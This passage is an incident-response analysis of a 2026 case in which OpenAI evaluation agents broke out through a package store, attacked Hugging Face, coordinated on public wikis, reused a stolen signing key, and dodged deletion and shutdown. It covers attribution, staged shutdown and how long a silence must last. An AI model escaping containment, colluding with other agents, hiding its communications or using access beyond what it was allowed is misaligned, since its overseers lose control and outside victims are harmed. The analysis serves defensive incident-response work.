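OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, after discovering the first compromise of the package store. This did not solve the attribution problem, because agents soon found that they could use parts of the rebuilt store without logging in, and those requests carried no credential. A separate credential for each run would have narrowed the search, but only if the store had required one for every request.

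Investigators therefore had to identify agents mainly from what they wrote. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The copy held about 1.2 million entries in the agents' usual message format, most of them fragments of files, along with about 63,000 ordinary messages. To find the agents behind them, OpenAI searched transcripts for the board's location and the prefix agents put on each message, which produced 1,196 transcripts. An earlier search for signs of particular steps in the intrusion had produced only about 285. Investigators who relied on the earlier search would have seen the most conspicuous agents and missed most of the others.

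METR and Redwood tested the larger set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the transcripts recorded only slightly more than 90% of that activity.

The names on the board did not reliably identify who had posted a message. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and several agents could have the same task. Any agent could also post under another's name, and at least one did so by accident. Some agents later began signing messages cryptographically, but they had sent only 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but it did not connect that key to a run in OpenAI's records. To make that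 connection, an investigator had to find the transcript containing the action that posted the message.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. METR and Redwood also found unreliable passages in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined, so records kept where agents cannot access them are stronger evidence.

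OpenAI also had more than one group of agents active outside its systems that summer. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, judges that the agents on the German programming wiki were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, so correctly tracing an incident to OpenAI could still have led to the wrong group.

### From the run to the model

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models at once, so identifying the evaluation did not identify the model. METR and Redwood attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be around 35 of the 700. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

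The two models had very different roles. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and working with other agents, among other abilities, and only a few staff used it. Its agents carried out the main chain of actions, from the first access to Hugging Face's servers to the theft of private data and code.

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did less, and some of their work depended on what other agents had shared. One agent tested Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed and created a repository. Another repeated a method that had already worked and ran code on a different server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. A third copied a few rows from a private dataset. A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows from another dataset.

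This sharing undermined the common practice of connecting attacks by the attackers' methods and tools. In July, agents posted working methods for others to copy, so a method found on a Hugging Face server could have come from either model. Similarly, an agent that had a stolen credential must have had access to the board or to some other copy, but either model could have stolen it.

The agents that reused leftover key material on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as OpenAI's next planned model, Astra, but with different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). An investigator who assumed that the agents holding the material had also stolen it would have blamed the wrong model.

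An investigator needs to know a model's configuration as well as its name to judge which other systems might share the problem. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the evaluation ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its commercial service, so tracing an action to GPT-5.6 Sol did not mean that the version available to customers would have behaved the same way.

### The records an investigator needs

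In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues listed records for finding an incident's causes. Many of these records also help identify the agent involved.

| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outside material the agent received, its reasoning, responses and actions | What the agent was asked to do and what it did |
| Logs from the software around the model, such as filters and the code that passes commands to tools | Whether other components recorded the same actions |
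| Times, locations, and identifiers for sessions, models and components | Which run and model to examine, and whether the times fit |
| Exact model and system version, settings and change logs | Which checkpoint and configuration the agent used |
| Tools and their versions, attempted actions, information returned and errors | Whether the agent's actions match those the victim saw |
| How the agent gained access to each tool, including any account it created | Where a credential came from and who else might hold it |
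| The state of each tool before, during and after use | What the agent changed or left behind |

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to be ready to let investigators try to reproduce what happened, using the same version of the model in the same environment. METR and Redwood could not do this with the research model because they could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

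The July investigation also suggests two additions. Ezell and colleagues organise their records mainly around a known agent, but an investigator responding to an outside report may start with only an address or a stolen credential, so the records need to be searchable by those details across every run. Developers should also keep copies of what agents write to shared services, because the message board connected hundreds of agents whose separate transcripts would have been much harder to piece together.

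This tracing works only if the records still exist when someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic's policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. A developer that applied the 30-day limit to its research runs would often lose the evidence before it knew to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after 54 days, and it made the link to the May misuse of Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, 55 days after the misuse.

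Storing records for longer costs more and creates privacy risks, so Ezell and colleagues suggest doing so only for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases or help with financial decisions. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores none of their data. If one of their agents caused harm, the developer might have no transcript to search and would have to rely on the customer's records and the victim's.

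## Linking activity to a developer from outside the company

A victim can usually describe in detail what happened on its own systems, but it knows very little about where the activity came from. In the retailer's case, the payment company can list the forty false refunds and the time of each to the second, but it can't see that the retailer runs twenty agents, what instructions they had, or whether an agent sent the refunds.

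| What outsiders can see | What they can learn from it | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Whose machines made the last connection | Who was controlling those machines |
| Accounts, names and credentials | Which identities the intruder used | Whether the intruder owned, stole or invented them |
| Timing | How fast the activity was and when it stopped | Which runs were active, and why they ended |
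| Commands, files and messages | What the intruder seemed to be trying to do | The prompt, the model and most of its reasoning |

Outsiders can also misjudge how many agents are involved. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), treats the intruder as a single agent. METR and Redwood Research, which could read OpenAI's transcripts, counted about 700 agents.

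### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion when its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several signals. Staff first tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This let them separate real damage from decoys and list the credentials the intruder had touched.

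The team concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible after seeing the swarm of short-lived sandboxes and a control system that moved itself between public services. The actions that Hugging Face later recovered averaged one every 22 seconds, day and night, for four and a half days. That rate suggests automation, but an ordinary attack script can work much faster. The intruder's ability to adapt is better evidence of a model. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's description of an intruder that changed channels when blocked, went back to earlier leads and rebuilt its tools in each new environment.

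Hugging Face could not tell whose agent it was. Its disclosure of 16 July said the agent might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or on a downloadable model without restrictions. It actually came from OpenAI's own testing. Anyone acting on the first guess would have asked AI companies to search their customers' accounts, and OpenAI could have searched all of its customers' accounts without finding the runs responsible.

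By 16 July Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Police can demand customer records that a hosting company would probably refuse to give another business, but this takes time. Publishing quickly let Hugging Face reach companies it had no reason to contact, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) came out on 20 July, the public still did not know whose agent it was.

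While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox that the agents were using as a base. Schneier on Security quotes the company as saying that it matched these logs to commands, answers submitted to the evaluation and its own platform's records. Most victims don't get such logs, and without them Hugging Face would have had records only of the actions that reached its own systems.

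Outside logs can also fill gaps in the developer's account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the earliest administrator-level command Hugging Face recovered from an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30. The two companies may be describing different events, or OpenAI's records may be missing the first four and a half hours.

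### When the trail leads to a third company

The sandbox could easily have led investigators to the wrong party. Four organisations or groups had a visible connection to the attack but had not launched it.

| Trace | Who might seem responsible | That party's actual role |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on Modal's systems | Modal | It rented computing power to a customer, and said that its platform and isolation had held |
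| An application in a customer's account | The customer | It ran an application that outsiders could reach |
| The label "CyberGym" on the application | The maintainers of CyberGym, a set of hacking tests | An unknown party had put the label on its own installation, which differed from the original |
| An evaluation based on ExploitGym | ExploitGym's maintainers | They had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation |

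Hugging Face had to correct its account of these roles. The version published on 27 July placed the sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure. On 30 July the company clarified that a user of the provider had hosted it, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had not been involved. The first version could have led readers to think that the provider, Modal, had a security failure, which would have made its other customers worry about their data for no reason.

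An IP address identifies only the last machine in a chain. If half of all intruders work through somebody else's machines, then when investigators trace an attack to a customer's account, there is only an even chance that the customer is responsible. To find out more, they need the hosting company to preserve the account's records, and they need to examine connections into the machine as well as out of it. Commands arriving from elsewhere shortly before each attack would suggest that the customer was another victim. In that case, the investigators have to repeat the process with the address the commands came from, and each company they ask may require a legal order before it answers.

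### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the first report on the agents that had been exchanging messages on DseWiki. The four had started without a particular developer in mind. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) explains that the attack on Hugging Face prompted them to look for other agents on the public internet, and that they used an AI model to suggest kinds of website to check.

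Activity on DseWiki was unusually easy for outsiders to trace. People had edited the site only 20 times in the previous decade, according to collusion.wiki, so a burst of activity was unlikely to be human. DseWiki is also one of the few websites that both keep most of their edit history and publicly show visitors' network addresses.

Willison's summary of the timeline begins on 11 May, when agents tried out edits on another wiki. On DseWiki, the moderator was deleting pages by 2 June, nine days after the agents' first successful edit. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity fell to zero on 22 June and returned briefly in July. Published totals range from more than 15,000 to about 18,000 posts.

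The researchers had five main reasons to suspect OpenAI, each with a possible innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Weight alone |
|---|---|---|
| About 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | Azure rents machines to a great many companies | Weak |
| Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose such a name | Weak |
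| Addresses that OpenAI lists for its own tool requested pages | Members of the public asked the tool to open them | Very weak |
| Someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network on 21 June | An employee was curious, or was checking on agents that belonged to somebody else | Moderate |
| The edits stopped on 22 June | The task ended, or the deletions made the wiki useless | Weak, but much stronger alongside the visits |

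An outside researcher can combine odds in the same way a developer can with its own records. Suppose the researcher starts with a 10% suspicion that OpenAI was running the agents, or odds of 1 to 9. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* notes that OpenAI sometimes uses Azure. If there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's agents would post from Azure and a 20% chance that somebody else's would, the likelihood ratio is 3, and edits from Azure raise the suspicion only to 25%. Even 17,000 edits from Azure are close to a single piece of evidence, because whoever ran the agents probably chose a cloud provider once.

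Names are weak evidence of who is running the agents because the agents chose them. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected* reports that some agents posted under a near-copy of the site administrator's name, which is not proof that the administrator was behind them. A hoaxer could just as easily have written "OpenAIResearcher", and agents that another company had built on OpenAI's models might use the name without any intent to deceive. If names like these are five times as likely when OpenAI is running the agents as when it isn't, they would raise an initial 10% estimate that OpenAI is responsible to about 36%.

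Multiplying the two ratios gives about 63%, but the two signs are not really independent. A company that builds on OpenAI's models may well also rent its machines from Microsoft, so its agents could easily show both. If, after accounting for Azure, the names are only twice as likely to appear when OpenAI is responsible as when it isn't, the address and the names together give a 40% probability that OpenAI is responsible.

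The requests from OpenAI's tool add almost no evidence about which developer was responsible. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes one such tool as an intermediary, meaning end users can direct it. A signed request could confirm that the tool was genuine, but not who was directing it. BrightEdge, a marketing software company, estimates that OpenAI accounts for 96% of visits that AI tools make to websites on users' behalf, so any AI tool that opened the wiki's pages would very probably have been OpenAI's. On that figure, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.04.

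The visits on 21 June are much stronger evidence. SiliconANGLE describes visits from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco that looked like a person browsing the site. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that an OpenAI employee would come across this obscure wiki during the month even if the company had no connection to the agents. The chance that the edits would then stop the day after the visit by coincidence was roughly one in thirty, so the chance of both is 1 in 300. If OpenAI was responsible, the chance that its staff would look at the site from the office the day before the runs ended might be one in six. The evidence is then 50 times as likely if OpenAI was responsible as if it wasn't, which raises the 40% suspicion to about 97%.

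But this calculation treats everyone other than OpenAI as having no connection with it. If one of OpenAI's customers was running the agents, OpenAI's staff might have noticed the misuse, visited the wiki and closed the customer's account, and the edits would have stopped in the same way. The visits and the stop are good evidence that OpenAI knew about the agents and could end their activity, but much weaker evidence that it had launched them.

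The agents' messages concerned timed questions in several rounds, which suggested training or testing. This was only weak evidence that a developer was running the agents, because customers test agents too. The researchers could not see the agents' prompts or unposted reasoning. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or an evaluation, and they called their account a best guess.

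### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI confirmed the central finding the next day. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), the company said its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had departed from what people intended. It also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to develop one.

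OpenAI did not explain what it had known or when. Reuters' sources said officials had learned of the incident some weeks before the September report, while the visits suggest that somebody at the company knew on 21 June. Both could be true, since the people running a task can stop it without telling senior staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, takes the visits as evidence that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face, and calls its later silence a cover-up. The logs support the first claim if "OpenAI" means some of its employees, but they can't show which executives knew or why those executives said nothing.

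The sources also told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation of the incident were false. Willison points out that this denial is narrow.

OpenAI had reported the incident to at least one regulator, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the general-purpose models it considers riskiest must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the researchers published their findings.

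### The search for other sites

Volunteers began finding more sites within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent and had it search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Others searched for identical strings of text, or for the same obscure questions about cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six individuals or groups for *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. In some cases, investigators also traced activity to Azure addresses, which have the weakness already described.

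Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Von Arx's group listed 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had found at least 14. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 sites.

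Part of the difference may come from what each group counts as a site. One retired developer, Helmut Leitner, hosts six of the affected wikis, which could count as six sites or as one host. The groups also looked in different places and may have required different amounts of evidence. Most finds consisted of only a few posts, but a high school teacher's chemistry wiki had close to 30 edits, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on text-sharing sites.

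Axios reports that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. They could show that a message resembled those on the German wiki, but not who was running the agent that wrote it. A large search also produces false matches. If a phrase appears by chance on one page in 10,000, an agent that checks 100,000 pages should find about ten. Searching for longer strings or requiring several matches on the same page reduces the problem.

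After 4 September, anyone could copy names and phrases from the published data and plant them on another site. A matching message from June, in an edit history that its author could not alter, is therefore much better evidence than one that appeared after publication.

OpenAI did not directly tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. It had acknowledged writing to several, but Axios found that it had identified only the German wiki. OpenAI added that a wider review had so far found nothing matching the scale or severity of the Hugging Face incident, which does not rule out many smaller cases. Shortly after Reuters published, the University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service was on the volunteers' lists, said that OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity". This makes the volunteers' finding more credible but does not confirm it.

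### Accusing the wrong developer, or saying nothing

A false public accusation can damage a company's reputation and lead it to shut down systems that had nothing to do with the incident. Investigators may also stop looking elsewhere, so the agents responsible may carry on while the wrong company searches its logs.

When a developer stays silent about an incident, other people remain exposed. DeGraff found that agents had written a user's access key for an FBI crime statistics service into a log that anyone could read. Leitner first heard from OpenAI about 80 days after the visits from its network, a few hours after Reuters showed the company its findings. By then the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Satter and Seetharaman report that OpenAI's email was unsigned and fell well short of what Leitner had expected.

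Von Arx believes that the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because the wiki edits stopped 19 days before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response still didn't know in early July that separate runs were communicating, and telling them about the wiki incident might have prevented the attack even without a public announcement.

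How confident a victim should be before naming a developer depends on how much harm a correct accusation would prevent and how much a wrong one would cause. Suppose that naming the right developer would prevent $10,000 of further harm, and naming the wrong one would cause $30,000. An accusation is then worth making only if the chance of being right is above 75% (30,000 / 40,000). Asking a company privately requires less confidence. If asking the wrong company would waste $1,000 of staff time and asking the right one would prevent the same $10,000 of harm, the question is worth sending once the chance of being right exceeds about 9% (1,000 / 11,000).

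Based on these figures, a researcher with only the Azure addresses and the names should have written to OpenAI rather than accused it publicly. The visits and the sudden stop would have justified saying publicly that OpenAI appeared to know about the agents. A victim with no suspect can still publish addresses, account names and times so developers can search their records.

### What to send a suspected developer

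A useful report lets the developer start searching at once. It should include:

- the start and end of the activity in UTC, the times of a few distinctive actions, and how accurate the victim's clocks are
- network addresses, including those of any third company's machines, with the times when each was in use
- account names, server names, file names and exact strings of text
- enough of each stolen credential to identify it, where the victim had stored it, and whether it still works
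- what the victim saw directly, what it has inferred, and any evidence that points to someone else
- whether the activity is continuing, and which hosting companies or police forces already know
- a named person who can answer questions at any hour

Victims should not send working passwords or customers' data, which would create a second leak if the message went astray.

The report should also ask the developer to search all its runs, including internal research and evaluations, for any contact with a listed address between two stated times. A general question such as "Were you involved?" invites a quick denial. The victim should ask the developer to suspend routine deletion of logs and, if it finds nothing, to say which records it searched. The victim should also telephone to check that somebody has read the message, to avoid a delay like the one in the Medicare case.

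It helps if the victim leaves one or two distinctive details out of its report to the developer, such as the name of a file the intruder left behind. If the developer finds the same name in its logs, the victim knows the match did not come from the report.

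## Confirming that a shutdown would stop the threat

Before relying on a shutdown to stop harmful activity traced to a particular system, responders should ask whether the harm would continue if that system stopped now. Even when they are confident that they have identified the right system (high attribution confidence, p), shutting it down may do little to stop the harm (a low stopping effect, s).

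If the false refunds continue after the retailer shuts down the agent it matched them to, the retailer needs to check several possible causes separately. Another agent might have the same faulty instructions, or somebody might be using a second key that the first agent created. A contractor might be running a copy of the agent on a computer that the retailer doesn't manage. Or the payment company might still be processing refunds that the agent scheduled before it stopped.

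| How the harm could continue | Example from July 2026 | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents or checkpoints are doing the same | About 700 agents on two models joined the attack | Search the records of every active run, on every checkpoint, for the same indicators and similar attempts |
| Leftover access still works | Agents reused key material that earlier agents had left in the package store | List every account, credential and program that the agents created or could read, cancel them, and confirm that they no longer work |
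| Copies run where the developer has no control | None reported | Find out who has read or copied the weights, and where |
| The damage spreads by itself | Agents put their own software in the package store under a trusted name | List scheduled jobs and altered files, and find out which systems have used them |

For the first check, counting agents can give a misleading value of s. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so shutting it down would have left only about 35, all on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early in the attack, a shutdown might have prevented nearly all further harm, since some of the remaining agents' work depended on what others had shared. Later, the message board held stolen credentials and working methods, and 35 agents could have done a lot of harm with them.

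A signing key, which a service uses to mark credentials as genuine, matters much more than most credentials because anyone who holds it can make new ones. According to OpenAI, the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used a stolen signing key. Deleting their accounts would have achieved little while the service still accepted that key, so responders also had to replace it and make sure the service rejected anything signed with the old one.

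Programs can also keep running after the agents that placed them are stopped. During the attack, a program that agents had placed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped all its agents, the program would still have been there, and anyone who could write to the place where it looked for commands could have used it.

OpenAI found that the agents had replaced software in the package store with an altered version, but found no evidence that any other workload had used it. If one of the evaluation's target machines had restarted, it could have fetched and run the altered version automatically, even with every agent switched off.

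### The package store, 5 to 8 July

OpenAI's response in early July removed the agents' route to the internet but left the cause of their behaviour in place. OpenAI's timeline gives the sequence in UTC:

- 5 July, 19:50: responders recovering the failed package store notice unusual activity and open a security incident. They take the store offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials.
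- 6 July, 01:16: a rebuilt store comes online, less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI has blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator control.
- 7 July: cyber evaluations resume.
- 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the public internet, about 47 hours after the rebuild.
- 8 July, 16:01: agents start a new message board in the rebuilt store.

The repair blocked the old method. At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. It is unclear from the timeline whether agents or OpenAI's own testers made these attempts. If agents did, they were still trying to get out after the repair.

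Closing a route is enough when a system uses it only because it is available, but these agents had reasons to look for another. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and one another through the store. When the evaluations resumed, similar agents faced the same tasks, with access to a store that had fewer flaws.

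The large number of agents made another escape more likely. Suppose each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a new route. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but if 20,000 agents try independently, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. If engineers halve each agent's chance, the overall chance falls only to about 63%. And once the agents have a message board, an agent that finds a route can share it with the rest.

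Staff who investigated the 27 June alert had found the agents' message board and, according to OpenAI, traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. The leaders handling the July incident did not know this. Knowing it would have given them a reason to examine the evaluation as well as the store.

Hugging Face also had to rely on closing routes, because the agents were running on other companies' machines. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company blocked the entry points, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It also checked that the software it publishes was clean. Hugging Face found no record of actions by the agents after 13 July, so these steps appear to have protected it. They did not protect OpenAI, whose own systems came under attack from agents six days later.

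After an incident like this, responders have to decide when it is safe to restart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that if they relax containment before neutralising the threat, they return to the conditions they started with. The paper is about catastrophes and does not test its framework on real incidents, but its argument closely fits what happened on 7 July. The pause in cyber evaluations had contained the agents, and OpenAI ended it after fixing the store, but had not changed what made agents look for a way out.

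OpenAI could instead have restarted a small batch of agents, blocked their outside connections with a control separate from the store, and watched whether they tried to reach the internet. METR traces the incident to runs launched from 7 July, so agents took at most a little over a day to reach it. A one-day trial might have caught them if it had included enough agents and someone had monitored the store's outgoing requests.

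### How the stop widened from 19 to 29 July

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI stopped far more than the package store. Each step covered something the previous one had left out.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What could still have continued |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Active ExploitGym runs | Use of accounts and files the agents had left behind |
| First hours of 20 July | 22 administrator accounts, 311 message stores and six computing environments, all made or used by agents | New runs of the evaluation |
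| Later on 20 July | All new launches of ExploitGym | Other work on the same models |
| By 23 July | All reported work on the research model family | Work on derivative models, or work missing from the reports |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Work on checkpoints nobody had found |
| 29 July | One more little-used checkpoint in the family | Unknown |

Ending the active runs stopped the agents but did not disable their accounts. If a responder had deleted only the administrator account that an agent created that afternoon, more than 20 others would still have worked. OpenAI also replaced the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the wider cluster, its database and its storage, in case responders had missed some of the agents' access.

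After a run is stopped, a researcher or an automatic scheduler can start another a minute later. On 20 July OpenAI blocked new launches of ExploitGym by making every attempt fail and removing it from the list of available evaluations. It also restricted network access for other research work.

Agents also behaved this way outside the evaluation. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to get into the package store on 8 May because its spreadsheet task needed files it could not download. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note in the store asking for a missing file about proteins. Neither task was about hacking. An investigator who knew this would expect the research model to cause trouble outside ExploitGym, which is a good reason to shut down the model family as well as the evaluation.

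But shutting down the family alone would not have stopped the agents that reused the stolen signing key on 19 July, because they ran on a different internal model. It would also have left GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers. OpenAI therefore also needed the block on ExploitGym.

The steps on 23 and 25 July depended on records of which models existed and where they were running. A derivative model may inherit behaviour from the model it came from, even if its name doesn't show the connection. The checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the count on 23 July was at least one short. OpenAI describes it as low-traffic, which may explain why nobody noticed it sooner. A low-traffic checkpoint can still be dangerous if a single agent can find a new route.

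Responders can estimate how many checkpoints they have missed by comparing two lists compiled in different ways. Suppose a developer's launch records show 40 checkpoints in a family and its network traffic shows 30, with 27 appearing on both lists. The launch records include 27 of the 30 seen in traffic, or 90%. If they also include 90% of the whole family, the family has about 44 checkpoints. The two lists together contain 43, so about one is missing.

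This estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list doesn't make a checkpoint more likely to appear on the other. Little-used checkpoints are likely to be missing from both lists, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate.

OpenAI has not reported any further harm by the agents after the first stops took effect, so nobody can show that the later stops prevented harm. The early steps also came so close together that responders could not have told which of them ended the activity. Moving quickly was probably worth losing that information, because agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and waiting to see the effect of each step would have given them more time there.

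### Stopping in stages

When harm is slower, responders can learn more by stopping one thing at a time:

1. Save the evidence, including logs, shared messages and a list of everything running.
2. Pause the part most likely to be responsible, without deleting it.
3. Watch the places where the harm appeared, and anywhere else the same agents could reach.
4. If the harm continues, pause the next part and keep the first one paused, because both may be at fault.

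Responders need to save evidence before stopping an agent because the shutdown can destroy that evidence. A short-lived sandbox, for example, may discard its files and memory when it closes. Evidence can also be lost while responders wait. OpenAI's timeline records that temporary environments and storage created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs. Copies held elsewhere may be incomplete. The threat intelligence firm whose findings appear in SC Media listed 544 items in the agents' two public repositories but retrieved only 510.

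Saved material also has to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents could still read the stolen signing key in the package store without logging in. An investigator should copy such files to separate storage, check that the copies are complete, and remove the originals.

Responders learn most if they change only one thing at a time. If the retailer pauses the suspected agent and disables the shared key together, the refunds will probably stop, but the retailer won't know whether the agent or a thief was sending them. If it has already ruled out scheduled refunds and pauses only the agent, any new refunds are coming from either another agent or somebody else who has the key.

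If the retailer doesn't suspect a particular agent, pausing them one at a time is slow. Suppose one of its twenty agents is sending five false refunds an hour, and staff watch for an hour after each pause. On average, the faulty agent will send about 48 more false refunds before staff reach it. Staff can instead pause ten agents, see whether the false refunds stop, and then keep dividing the group that contains the faulty agent. This takes at most five rounds and allows about 11 more false refunds on average, but it interrupts more of the other agents at the start. It can also give the wrong answer if two agents are at fault.

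Stopping agents in stages is riskier when they communicate, because the first pause can warn the rest. According to collusion.wiki, an agent on the German wiki noticed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Agents there also set up regular signals to discover when somebody would shut them down. Responders should therefore simultaneously pause all agents that share a message board.

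When an AI system deliberately undermines human control, Gruetzemacher recommends planned steps of increasing severity, because the system will adapt. For accidental loss of control, such as unexpected coordination between agents, Gruetzemacher instead recommends automatic cut-offs, reasoning that the trouble should end once the systems are disconnected. Disabling whatever the agents use to coordinate may then be enough to remove the threat.

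The July incident does not fit either category well. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to complete their tasks, with no wider aim of escaping human control, but they kept adapting. They had a new message board less than three days after the rebuilt package store came online. Disabling their means of coordination delayed the threat but did not remove it.

### How long a silence has to last

If harmful activity stops after a pause, responders have to decide how much silence counts as proof. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, which is roughly 163 an hour, or 27 every ten minutes. If the actions came independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none for a time t would be:

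chance of silence = e^(−rate × t)

The probability of seeing nothing for ten minutes by chance is less than one in 600 billion, so a responder who saw nothing for that long could be almost certain that something had changed.

But the rate varied widely. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, and the last two columns add averages. The first and last days were incomplete.

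| Date | Actions | Average per hour | Expected in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | 29 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 53 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 27 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 13 |

At the average rate for 10 July, the chance of a silent ten minutes was about one in 2,600. That is still small, but it is more than 200 million times the first estimate.

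Actions also came in bursts. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster was a single burst, the attack averaged only about 58 independent events an hour, and even at that average rate the chance of a silent ten minutes rises to about one in 16,000.

Ten quiet minutes would therefore still have been good evidence that the activity had paused, but they would not have shown that it had ended. According to collusion.wiki, agents edited the German wiki on 26 of the 30 days before they fell silent on 22 June. If each day had an independent 4 in 30 chance of being quiet, the probability of nine quiet days in a row would be about 1 in 75 million. Anyone relying on that calculation would have declared the activity over by the end of June, but there were more edits on 1 and 2 July.

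Thirty-three internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki on 26 June, midway through the pause in edits. The purpose of the visits is unknown, but anyone checking that day whether the agents had stopped would have found no edits since 22 June and been reassured five days too early.

Willison notes that the July edits concerned a different topic, so they may have come from a different run. If so, the run behind the June edits had ended, as the silence indicated. But the silence could not rule out another run whose agents would use the same wiki.

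The formula fails here because agents work in runs. Hundreds may start together when a researcher launches a job, stay busy for hours or days, and finish when their tasks or time run out. Nothing then happens until someone launches the next job, and the number of actions per hour during a run can't be used to estimate how long that gap will be. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident lists no events for more than six days, between the morning of 13 July and the alert on 19 July.

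Responders therefore need to compare the silence with the usual time between launches. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a stop worked and a 20% chance that the system is merely between runs. New runs start at random, on average once every five days, and any new run would misbehave at once. The chance that the system is between runs then changes as follows:

| Length of silence | Chance that the system is merely between runs |
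|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 20% |
| One day | 17% |
| Five days | 8% |
| Nine days | 4% |

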